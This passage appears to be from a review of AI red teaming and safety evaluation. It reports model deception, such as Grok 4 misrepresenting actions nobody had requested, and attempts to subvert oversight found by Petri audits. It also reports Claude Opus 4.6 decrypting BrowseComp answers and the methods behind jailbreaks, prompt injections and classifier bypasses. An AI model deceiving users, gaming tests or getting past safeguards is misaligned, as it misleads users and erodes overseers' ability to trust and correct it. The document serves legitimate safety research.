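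The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which has long been superseded, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. An untrained attacker got the target to break its safety rules 1 per cent of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. An attacker trained only for success reached 96 per cent, with a diversity score of 0.02, and the full method reached 79 per cent, with a score of 0.14. However, a general content filter judged success in these figures. On the tests written for the individual goals, the full method succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time, because the attacker had learned to trigger the filter largely regardless of its assigned goal. The method did better at hiding instructions in web pages and other outside material that the target reads. There, success was measured only by each goal's own test, and the attacker succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without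 training.

Later work has not made diversity rewards reliable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they improved some attackers but caused training to collapse for others. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only when an attack exceeds a set level of effectiveness. With a threshold of 0.5, the nonsense in the table would receive a reward of 0.02, however large the weight on novelty.

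### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag a harmless response, which is a false positive, or pass a harmful one, which is a false negative. False positives are the bigger problem when real failures are rare.

Suppose a target fails on 0.1 per cent of attacks and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless responses. In 100,000 attacks, the target fails 100 times. Even if the judge catches all 100 failures, it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless responses. Fewer than one in twenty flagged responses is a real failure, and the reported failure rate is 2.1 per cent, about 21 times the true rate.

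The same judge would be good enough for a weak target. If the target failed on 40 per cent of attacks, the judge would flag 40,000 real failures and only 1,200 harmless responses. So a judge that worked well on last year's model may give misleading results on this year's simply because the new model fails less often.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

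When failures are rare, this correction requires a more precise estimate of the false-positive rate than evaluators usually have. If the evaluator in the example believed the false-positive rate to be 1.9 per cent instead of 2, the corrected failure rate would be 0.2 per cent, twice the true rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent for its automated judging, based on a check against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. Even if all 600 responses had been harmless, chance could easily have moved that figure by half a percentage point.

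The same check found that the automated judging missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks, and 33 per cent of those in biology. These misses are harder to correct than false positives because people seldom look at responses that a judge has passed. A person can read a false positive and discard it, and reading 2,098 flagged responses is much less work than reading 100,000. Perez and colleagues suggested setting the judge to flag more responses, though this would also produce more false positives.

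*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for automated judges. Human labellers examined 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining the judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. The selection was unusually hard because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges perform near chance on ordinary traffic. But it still matters for attack success rates, which count the responses that a judge flags.

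Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The Best-of-N attack can try a request thousands of times. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

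Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack. The team gave eight judges from published research the same responses from two models under one type of attack. Success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, while a single human annotator found 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 for the other. With only one annotator, the human labels are a reference point rather than the truth. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. Of 76 red teaming papers the team reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

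Training an attacker on a judge's scores can reward it for exploiting the judge's mistakes, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem. A high score doesn't show whether the attacker found a weakness in the target or in the judge.

### Agents that audit other models

Some failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), take a whole conversation to appear. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates the search for them. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then talks to the target model through simulated users and tools, and the software scores and summarises what the target did. Testing a new hypothesis takes a researcher only minutes of hands-on work.

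Petri's first release covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Its tests elicited deception, attempts to subvert human oversight, and cooperation with misuse. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds against every target, and three judge models scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent what it had done when questioned.

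These scores are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the two best-scoring targets, and Anthropic built both that model and Petri. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see its results as neutral. By then Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

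Anthropic also runs a larger audit of its own. In April 2026, it ran 2,300 sessions on Claude Mythos Preview, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scored roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the system card. Such audits can produce results unfavourable to the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" from an earlier model.

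The amount of computing required varies enormously. Each of Tava's runs produced 36,864 attacks in training, using one graphics processor per job. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have taken one processor about 80 years.

Nobody knows how many faults a real model has, so researchers measure the share of faults an auditor finds by training known faults into a model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a red teaming agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten implanted behaviours. A second agent wrote tests for specified behaviours, and 88 per cent of the tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. An investigator agent looked for a single goal that a model had been trained to hide. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts and often failed because it became fixed on an early hypothesis.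 The success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings.

Those figures probably overstate the investigator's ability, since Anthropic developed and tested it on the same hidden-goal exercise. Implanted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The red teaming agent found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents on a common test.

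### What automated red teaming misses

An automated judge scores only what it was set up to score. Perez and colleagues found the phone numbers in the chatbot's answers because they had written a program to look for them. A judge of offensive language would have passed nearly all of those answers, and a judge that read only transcripts would have missed GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices. Software can widen the search a little. Perez and colleagues had a model list groups of people the chatbot might insult, and the list included many they might not have considered, but they had already decided to look for insults. Anthropic's red teaming agent comes closer to an open search because nobody gave it a list of the implanted behaviours, though a person still had to recognise them in the transcripts.

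To check a judge on harms that take expertise or local knowledge to recognise, developers need people with that knowledge to label the cases. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program can tell whether malicious code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The labels behind *AI Security Leaderboard* came from specialists in red teaming, not in biology or chemistry, so the share of biological jailbreaks that its judge missed is uncertain.

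An attacker model's own safety training can also make it less effective. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors asked to play a malicious user either refuse or fail to draw out harmful work, which makes the target look safer than it is. To avoid this problem, Beutel and colleagues trained their attacker from a model without guardrails.

Auditing agents also miss failures that depend on something outside the simulation. An auditor that invents a company's files and emails as it goes may contradict itself, and the target may detect that it is in a test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents different details each time, so two runs of the same scenario are hard to compare. Researchers have responded by using more real material. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes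 audits that run the target inside coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor continues from records of real coding sessions.

An automated auditor that simulates the replies of a website or database can't find bugs in the real system. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied on two flaws in the product's software, and a simulation of that software would have included them only by chance.

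## Human and automated red teaming tried on the same systems

Several studies have let people and software attack the same AI systems, and their results conflict. Software did better on puzzles with a known answer, while people did better against defences published by other researchers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the studies' rules, such as how long attackers had and what counted as success.

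### Puzzles with a known answer

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its puzzles, the attacker has to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string of characters. The site checks the string automatically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles.

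People who used any automation solved a puzzle 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. But people who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. One user got the secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a word game. On another puzzle, an automated session succeeded on attempt 614, more attempts than most people would make by hand.

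The users chose their own methods, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about security than the average visitor, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But few people automate an easy puzzle, so automation faced harder ones. The researchers also had to infer from the logs who had used software, and they think they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. Since people set up the automation, the study compares people who used software with people who didn't.

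*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on 70 Crucible puzzles without human help, usually with ten runs per puzzle and up to 100 steps per run. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once. On the hardest puzzles, the models succeeded in 1.8 per cent of runs.

When a model did solve a puzzle, it usually took minutes. The paper reports that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard puzzles, but this comparison is misleading. People's average time on one puzzle was 2,440 hours, or more than three months, which must include nights, weekends and long stretches spent on other things.

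### Attacks on published defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people clearly outperformed automated attacks. Experienced red teamers attacked four defences, using 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Up to three people could try each request, with 30 minutes each. On three of the defences, they got a harmful answer to 51.7, 75.4 and 87.9 per cent of the requests. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3, 10.0 and 68.3 per cent, counting a request as a success if any one of the six worked. People also broke the fourth defence on 70.4 per cent of requests. Its developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks, but their tests may have used a different set-up.

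The automated attacks could send only one message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The automated attacks also used default settings and did not adjust to the defence they faced. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as proof that human red teaming is superior.

A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried much stronger automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting them to each of 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them.

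Both papers tested a defence known as circuit breakers. The six automated attacks of 2024 broke it on 8.3 per cent of requests, and the adapted attack of 2025 broke it on 100 per cent. The set-ups differed, so the 100 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 51.7 per cent that people achieved in 2024. But much of the human lead in 2024 was probably due to weak automated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition in which more than 500 participants tried to hijack AI agents with planted text. An automated search tried 29 of the same scenarios. In each of the 29, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent, or about 20, with up to 800 queries on each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the search did.

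Larger competitions have used only human attackers, so they can't rank the methods, but they do show how often a large group of people can succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models. Only about 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded, but the entrants got every model to violate its policies in every way the organisers had specified. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

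### Why the results disagree

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attackers' goals, the definition of success, the resources available and how researchers combine the results. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. The paper likens the usual mistake to comparing three-year survival on one medical treatment with two-year survival on another.

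The four direct comparisons differ in nearly all of these respects:

| Study | People | Software | Success | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three experts, 30 minutes each, many turns | Six standard attacks, one turn | A harmful answer | People |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand, 8 attempts per session | Users with automation, 472.5 attempts per session | A secret string | Software on success rate, people on speed |
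| Dawson and colleagues | Crucible users with no fixed time limit | Twelve models, up to 100 steps per run | A secret string | Software on speed, people on some of the hardest puzzles |
| Nasr and colleagues | A crowd, usually fewer than 500 per scenario | One adapted search, up to 800 queries | An unauthorised action by an agent | The crowd, but only one of three individuals |

Software is well suited to puzzles with a fixed answer because it can check immediately whether an attempt worked. A harmful answer is harder to recognise, so software trying to elicit one has to rely on a judge that can be wrong. This helps to explain why automation did well on Crucible, though the difference in the number of attempts may matter just as much.

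Even within one study, the success rate can depend on whether researchers count attempts or puzzles. On Crucible, 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8 per cent of the puzzles they tried. Comparing people's success rate per puzzle with software's success rate per attempt could therefore make people look about 25 times better even if both performed equally well.

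Crowds have a similar advantage because different people's attempts add up just as one attacker's repeated attempts do. Nasr and colleagues counted the crowd as successful if anyone in it succeeded, but they ran the automated search only once per scenario. They expect the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

Average success rates can understate what human red teamers can do, because open competitions attract beginners and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly. For one model in the competition, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded with a defence called Spotlighting. The defence may have made attacks more likely to succeed, but the rise could also have come from a change in who was submitting or how much practice they had.

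### One jailbreak, counted by attempt, hour and dollar

Anthropic protects its models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In a public challenge offering up to $15,000, people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats attacking an early version and found one universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that later found a universal jailbreak against a newer version, using 660,000 queries at a cost of $330. The attack took months to develop.

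The paper doesn't state how many hours people worked in those months. If three researchers worked full-time for three months, or about 1,500 hours, at $50 an hour, the development would have cost $75,000.

| Cost of the first universal jailbreak | People | Software | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300,000 | 660,000 | People |
| Hours of human work | 3,700 | 1,500 (assumed) | Software |
| Dollars, leaving out development | $15,000 | $330 | Software |
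| Dollars, including development | $15,000 | $75,330 (assumed) | People |

People cost less than software in the last row only because the organiser doesn't pay entrants who find nothing. If it had paid $50 an hour, the entrants' 3,700 hours would have cost $185,000, more than the software.

The ranking also depends on how often a developer can reuse the attack. Davies and colleagues beat a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 for another $210. If each new target cost about $300 and needed no further development, software would become cheaper than paying a $15,000 reward for each target at the sixth target. Rewards have since risen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000 for work on later versions. Against a $35,000 reward, software would be cheaper from the third target.

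A developer testing its own product can tolerate many failed queries, so the cost in dollars matters most. For a criminal, the number of attempts may matter more, because each one can be flagged. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On an ordinary account, the repeated warnings would probably have ended the attack early.

### Whether people and software find the same failures

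If both methods find the same failures, a developer gains little by paying for both. In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, people broke every scenario that the automated search broke, and about nine more. This comparison measures overlap only roughly, since two attackers can break the same scenario by exploiting different weaknesses.

The Crucible puzzles show a similar pattern. Dawson and colleagues give human results for 27 puzzles, and people had solved all of them. All twelve models failed on about five, including one that 99 of 444 people had solved. The models did well on one puzzle that only 4 of 69 users solved, with three models each solving it in one run out of ten. These comparisons favour people, because a puzzle counts as solved if any of dozens or hundreds of users solved it.

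Automated attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. Of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, the one that had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests failed against human attackers on 70.4 per cent of requests. Circuit breakers, which looked weaker against automated attacks, failed against human attackers on 51.7 per cent. Automated attacks were also less successful than human ones on some kinds of request, such as those for harassment or bullying.

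Commercial automated red teaming tools still leave large gaps. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four of them on 46 attack scenarios in ten agent applications, and together they covered 18. The benchmark did not include human red teamers, who might have missed many of the same scenarios.

### People working with AI tools

Mulla and colleagues recommend having people come up with attack strategies and software try the variations. Their data only weakly support this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a puzzle solved it 63.1 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for manual work alone but lower than the 76.9 per cent for automation alone. The mixed group may have faced harder puzzles, because some of its members probably turned to software only after they got stuck.

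*PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives more direct support. The researchers found that a tool that writes attacks from the point of view of different kinds of user made red teaming more effective overall for the people who worked with it.

The most detailed evidence on mixed teams comes from tests of ordinary software, so it may not carry over fully to attacks on AI. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of people looking for security flaws, in which only one person in each pair could use a language model. Those with the model scored 65.95 on average, against 26.75 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

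Of the 120 distinct problems found in that study, both groups found 46, only the group with the model found 58, and only the group without it found 16. Eleven of those 16 were rated high or critical. The best individual score, 158, also came from someone working without a model. The model helped most people a great deal, but a company that tested only with AI-assisted staff would have missed some serious flaws.

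People can also make the software less effective. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that poor prompting and gaps in participants' knowledge often limited teams of people and AI. An autonomous agent avoids the prompting problem because it writes its own prompts and chooses its own tools.

Human and automated red teaming can overlap. In 2024, one of the red teamers in Li and colleagues' study used a second chatbot to write material for an attack. Human attacks can also be reused in automated tests. The organisers of the 2025 agent competition saved 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models failed on nearly every type of violation within 10 to 100 attempts.

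### Whether people are still needed for creativity

One common argument for keeping human red teamers is that software can only vary known attacks, so people are needed to invent new ones. Some support for this comes from a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues reviewed their automated search's successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. However, they don't report the same check for the human entries, and most of those may have been familiar too.

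Other results count against the argument. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a type of attack proposed by a model succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for one designed by people. But the same system relied increasingly on attacks written by people, because they worked well and needed few resources. Davies and colleagues believe that theirs was the first fully automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers, and that every earlier public success had needed people. But their software handled only the classifiers, and people had spent months designing its search. To get past the model's own refusals, the team used a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

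All four direct comparisons used attackers from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish that people still have an edge over late-2026 models. Ordinary hacking contests suggest that the edge was already shrinking. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes a student competition in November 2025 in which an agent built on a general-purpose model scored 215 points, ahead of the best human teams at 205 and 200. The paper attributes the win to speed and persistent retrying of failed attacks. This was one event against students, but it shows that software can beat capable people without being more inventive.

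The evidence better supports a different human advantage, variety. Hundreds of people start from different ideas, and in Nasr and colleagues' competition at least one always succeeded. A single automated attacker's attacks tend to become less varied with training, and the attackers that Tava trained also shifted towards hypothetical scenarios. Developers might get some of the same variety by running many different automated attackers, but the four services tested in *GreyZone* still did not cover most of the scenarios.

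People also contribute before the attack begins. They designed the search that beat Anthropic's classifiers and chose which 29 scenarios to attack. Majumdar and colleagues accept that much of what companies call red teaming could be automated, but they want red teams to start before there is a model to attack, by asking whether a problem needs AI and what the system must never do. None of the experiments tested whether people do this early work better than a current model, because the researchers had already chosen the target in each one.

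## What safety benchmarks measure and how they go wrong

Attack success rates are hard to compare because each team of attackers chooses its own goals, budget and definition of success. Safety benchmark developers set all three before anyone tests a model. That makes the scores comparable, but testers can't follow up on a strange answer as red teamers can.

### Building a benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit association, began its AILuminate benchmark by defining the harms. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 categories, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and bad advice about health or elections. A written standard explains what counts as a violation in each.

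MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes a benchmark of more than 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half kept private for the official test. MLCommons acknowledges that these are not real users' prompts. The writers made them clear-cut so that the replies would be easy to judge, but a real person with bad intentions may be vague or misleading.

The next choice is the harness around the model. AILuminate's is about as simple as possible. The system receives one prompt and gives one reply, with no tools, so the benchmark doesn't test for harm that builds up over a long conversation.

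Several language models trained for the task label each reply as a violation or not, and people rate a small share of the replies to check the labels. The judging errors that distort automated red teaming can also distort these scores.

Finally, MLCommons turns the labels into a grade from Poor to Excellent. The grade depends on how a system's violations compare with those of several reference models, which MLCommons chose from the best open models with no more than 15 billion parameters. A good grade therefore means the system did well compared with fairly small models, and a company could earn one with a product that still fails regularly.

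Combining results into one number can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one chatbot gives violating replies to 1.1 per cent of prompts in each of the 12 hazard categories. Another gives them to 0.1 per cent of prompts in 11 categories and 12 per cent in the last, suicide and self-harm. If the categories are equally large, both chatbots have an overall rate of about 1.1 per cent, but a school should avoid the second. AILuminate grades each hazard separately as well as giving an overall grade, which helps reveal such differences.

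Anyone can repeat a benchmark once it exists, and the score depends much less on the testers' skill than a red teaming result does. Repeating it can also become very cheap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a statistical method that estimates the properties of each question and each model. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. The method could also detect when a company had changed the model behind its API.

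### Refusing harmful requests

The oldest and most common kind of safety benchmark measures how often a model refuses. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests published in 2024, became a standard source of test material, and Li and colleagues took their requests from it. Later that year, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined HarmBench with four other benchmarks and ran them on 24 models to help standardize safety evaluation. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluators of leading models were using only 12 of them as of March 2024. A developer could choose a few benchmarks that suited its model, and readers could not compare the results with anyone else's.

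Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticises HarmBench and AILuminate for testing only single-turn attacks, which understates the risk from attackers who persist. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Li and colleagues' experiment supports it, since most of the successful human attacks took several turns.

MLCommons has since tested 39 text models on AILuminate prompts, using known jailbreak techniques to disguise the harmful requests. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of the models received a lower grade than before, and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems were rated Very Good and none was rated Excellent. The results show that ordinary refusal scores are too optimistic, but they don't help a customer choose a product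 because MLCommons withheld the systems' names.

A benchmark that only counts refusals gives its best score to a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. If the score were a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67, and one that handled 90% of each group correctly would score 90.

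Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the right answer clear, but it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, which account for much of the disagreement about safety. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open models without any added filters. A determined attacker would encounter them the same way, but a gap between two scores may come from a filter rather than from the models.

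Current scores differ widely between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works, using private test items and attacks collected in public competitions. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons requests was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 50 attempts would succeed at least once 51 per cent of the time against Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Neon, which is less than a twofold difference.

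Some benchmarks measure the attacker's costs instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A dollar cost is easier to relate to a real attacker than a refusal rate, but the cost falls when someone finds a better attack.

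### Dangerous knowledge

In a test of dangerous knowledge, a high score is a cause for concern. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators, covers practical problems that virologists learn to solve in the laboratory and seldom write about. When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, since superseded several times, scored 43.8 per cent.

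The comparison with experts makes the score meaningful to people who know no virology. But each test question includes the problem and the relevant details, and has an answer, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one way to make testing more realistic than an exam. The company gave biology experts helpful-only models and let them try their own scenarios from beginning to end. The experts then rated how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. No novices took part, so the ratings were still the experts' opinions.

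### Autonomous work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. "Long" refers to the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at a figure called the time horizon:

1. Experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
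2. The AI agent attempts every task six times, and software checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the time horizon and *b* how steeply success declines, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

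For an agent with a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, the predicted chance of success is 80 per cent on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour one. Real agents are less regular. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it always succeeded on a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also a poor guide to how long an agent runs, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

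The time horizon has been most useful for showing a trend. METR (2026) estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (3.3-fold growth a year). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (roughly tenfold growth a year).

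The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for experts who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the times of those who succeeded understate the task's difficulty.

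Even a doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure.

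The choice of tasks matters more for predicting how well models will do real work. METR's original tasks had clear instructions and results that software could check. The November update added work that takes judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but they rated the newest models' work as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original ones.

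Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the METR trend implies horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because he had to estimate the METR side of the comparison from a general index of AI capability. They are consistent with the finding that models are improving quickly on well-specified tasks, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

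### Matching the harness to the claim

In the playbook it published in May 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that evaluators make. Each needs a different harness.

| Claim | Suitable harness | How a poor choice misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do this task | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build | A weak harness makes the system look less able than it is |
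| Safeguards: the protections withstand this attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's budget | Simple prompts make the protections look stronger than they are |
| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one harness or a set chosen in advance | Different set-ups get confused with differences between systems |

A single score can seldom support all three claims. A harness tuned to one model may show what that model can do, but it gives the model an unfair advantage in a ranking. A shared harness makes the ranking fairer but may leave out something that one of the models needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as it grows. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. METR compromises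 by using a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for each new model, then running the main test with that harness.

Scores also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a model is allowed to use. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget, so even the 100-million-token result is a lower bound. A government that treated the 10-million-token score as the model's limit would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

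OpenAI suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success. Suppose one model completes an attack in 10 per cent of runs at $50 a run, and another completes it in 50 per cent of runs at $400 a run. The second succeeds more often, but an attacker would pay about $800 per success with it, compared with $500 with the first.

The playbook's example for safeguards is AISI's test of GPT-5.5, in which the testers built a harness to reuse their jailbreak. Under the same advice, most refusal benchmarks would be unsuitable for claims about expert attackers, because these benchmarks send every model the same prompts and never adapt them.

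The three-way distinction is sound, but OpenAI has a stake in some of its recommendations. It proposes its own Codex software as a possible shared harness for coding comparisons. Codex is open source, so others can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other companies' models are. Using several harnesses chosen in advance would reduce any such advantage.

### Leaked answers and broken tasks

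Contamination occurs when a model was trained on the answers or can look them up. Developers train models on much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure information online, is particularly exposed because the model searches the web during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers found in academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score in those runs did not reflect the kind of search that the benchmark's builders wanted to measure.

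The usual remedy is to use private questions, as MLCommons and Gray Swan do, but outsiders can't check whether those questions are any good.

A benchmark task may be flawed because files are missing, the answer key is wrong or the instructions leave out something the scoring software requires. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat (METR, 2026).

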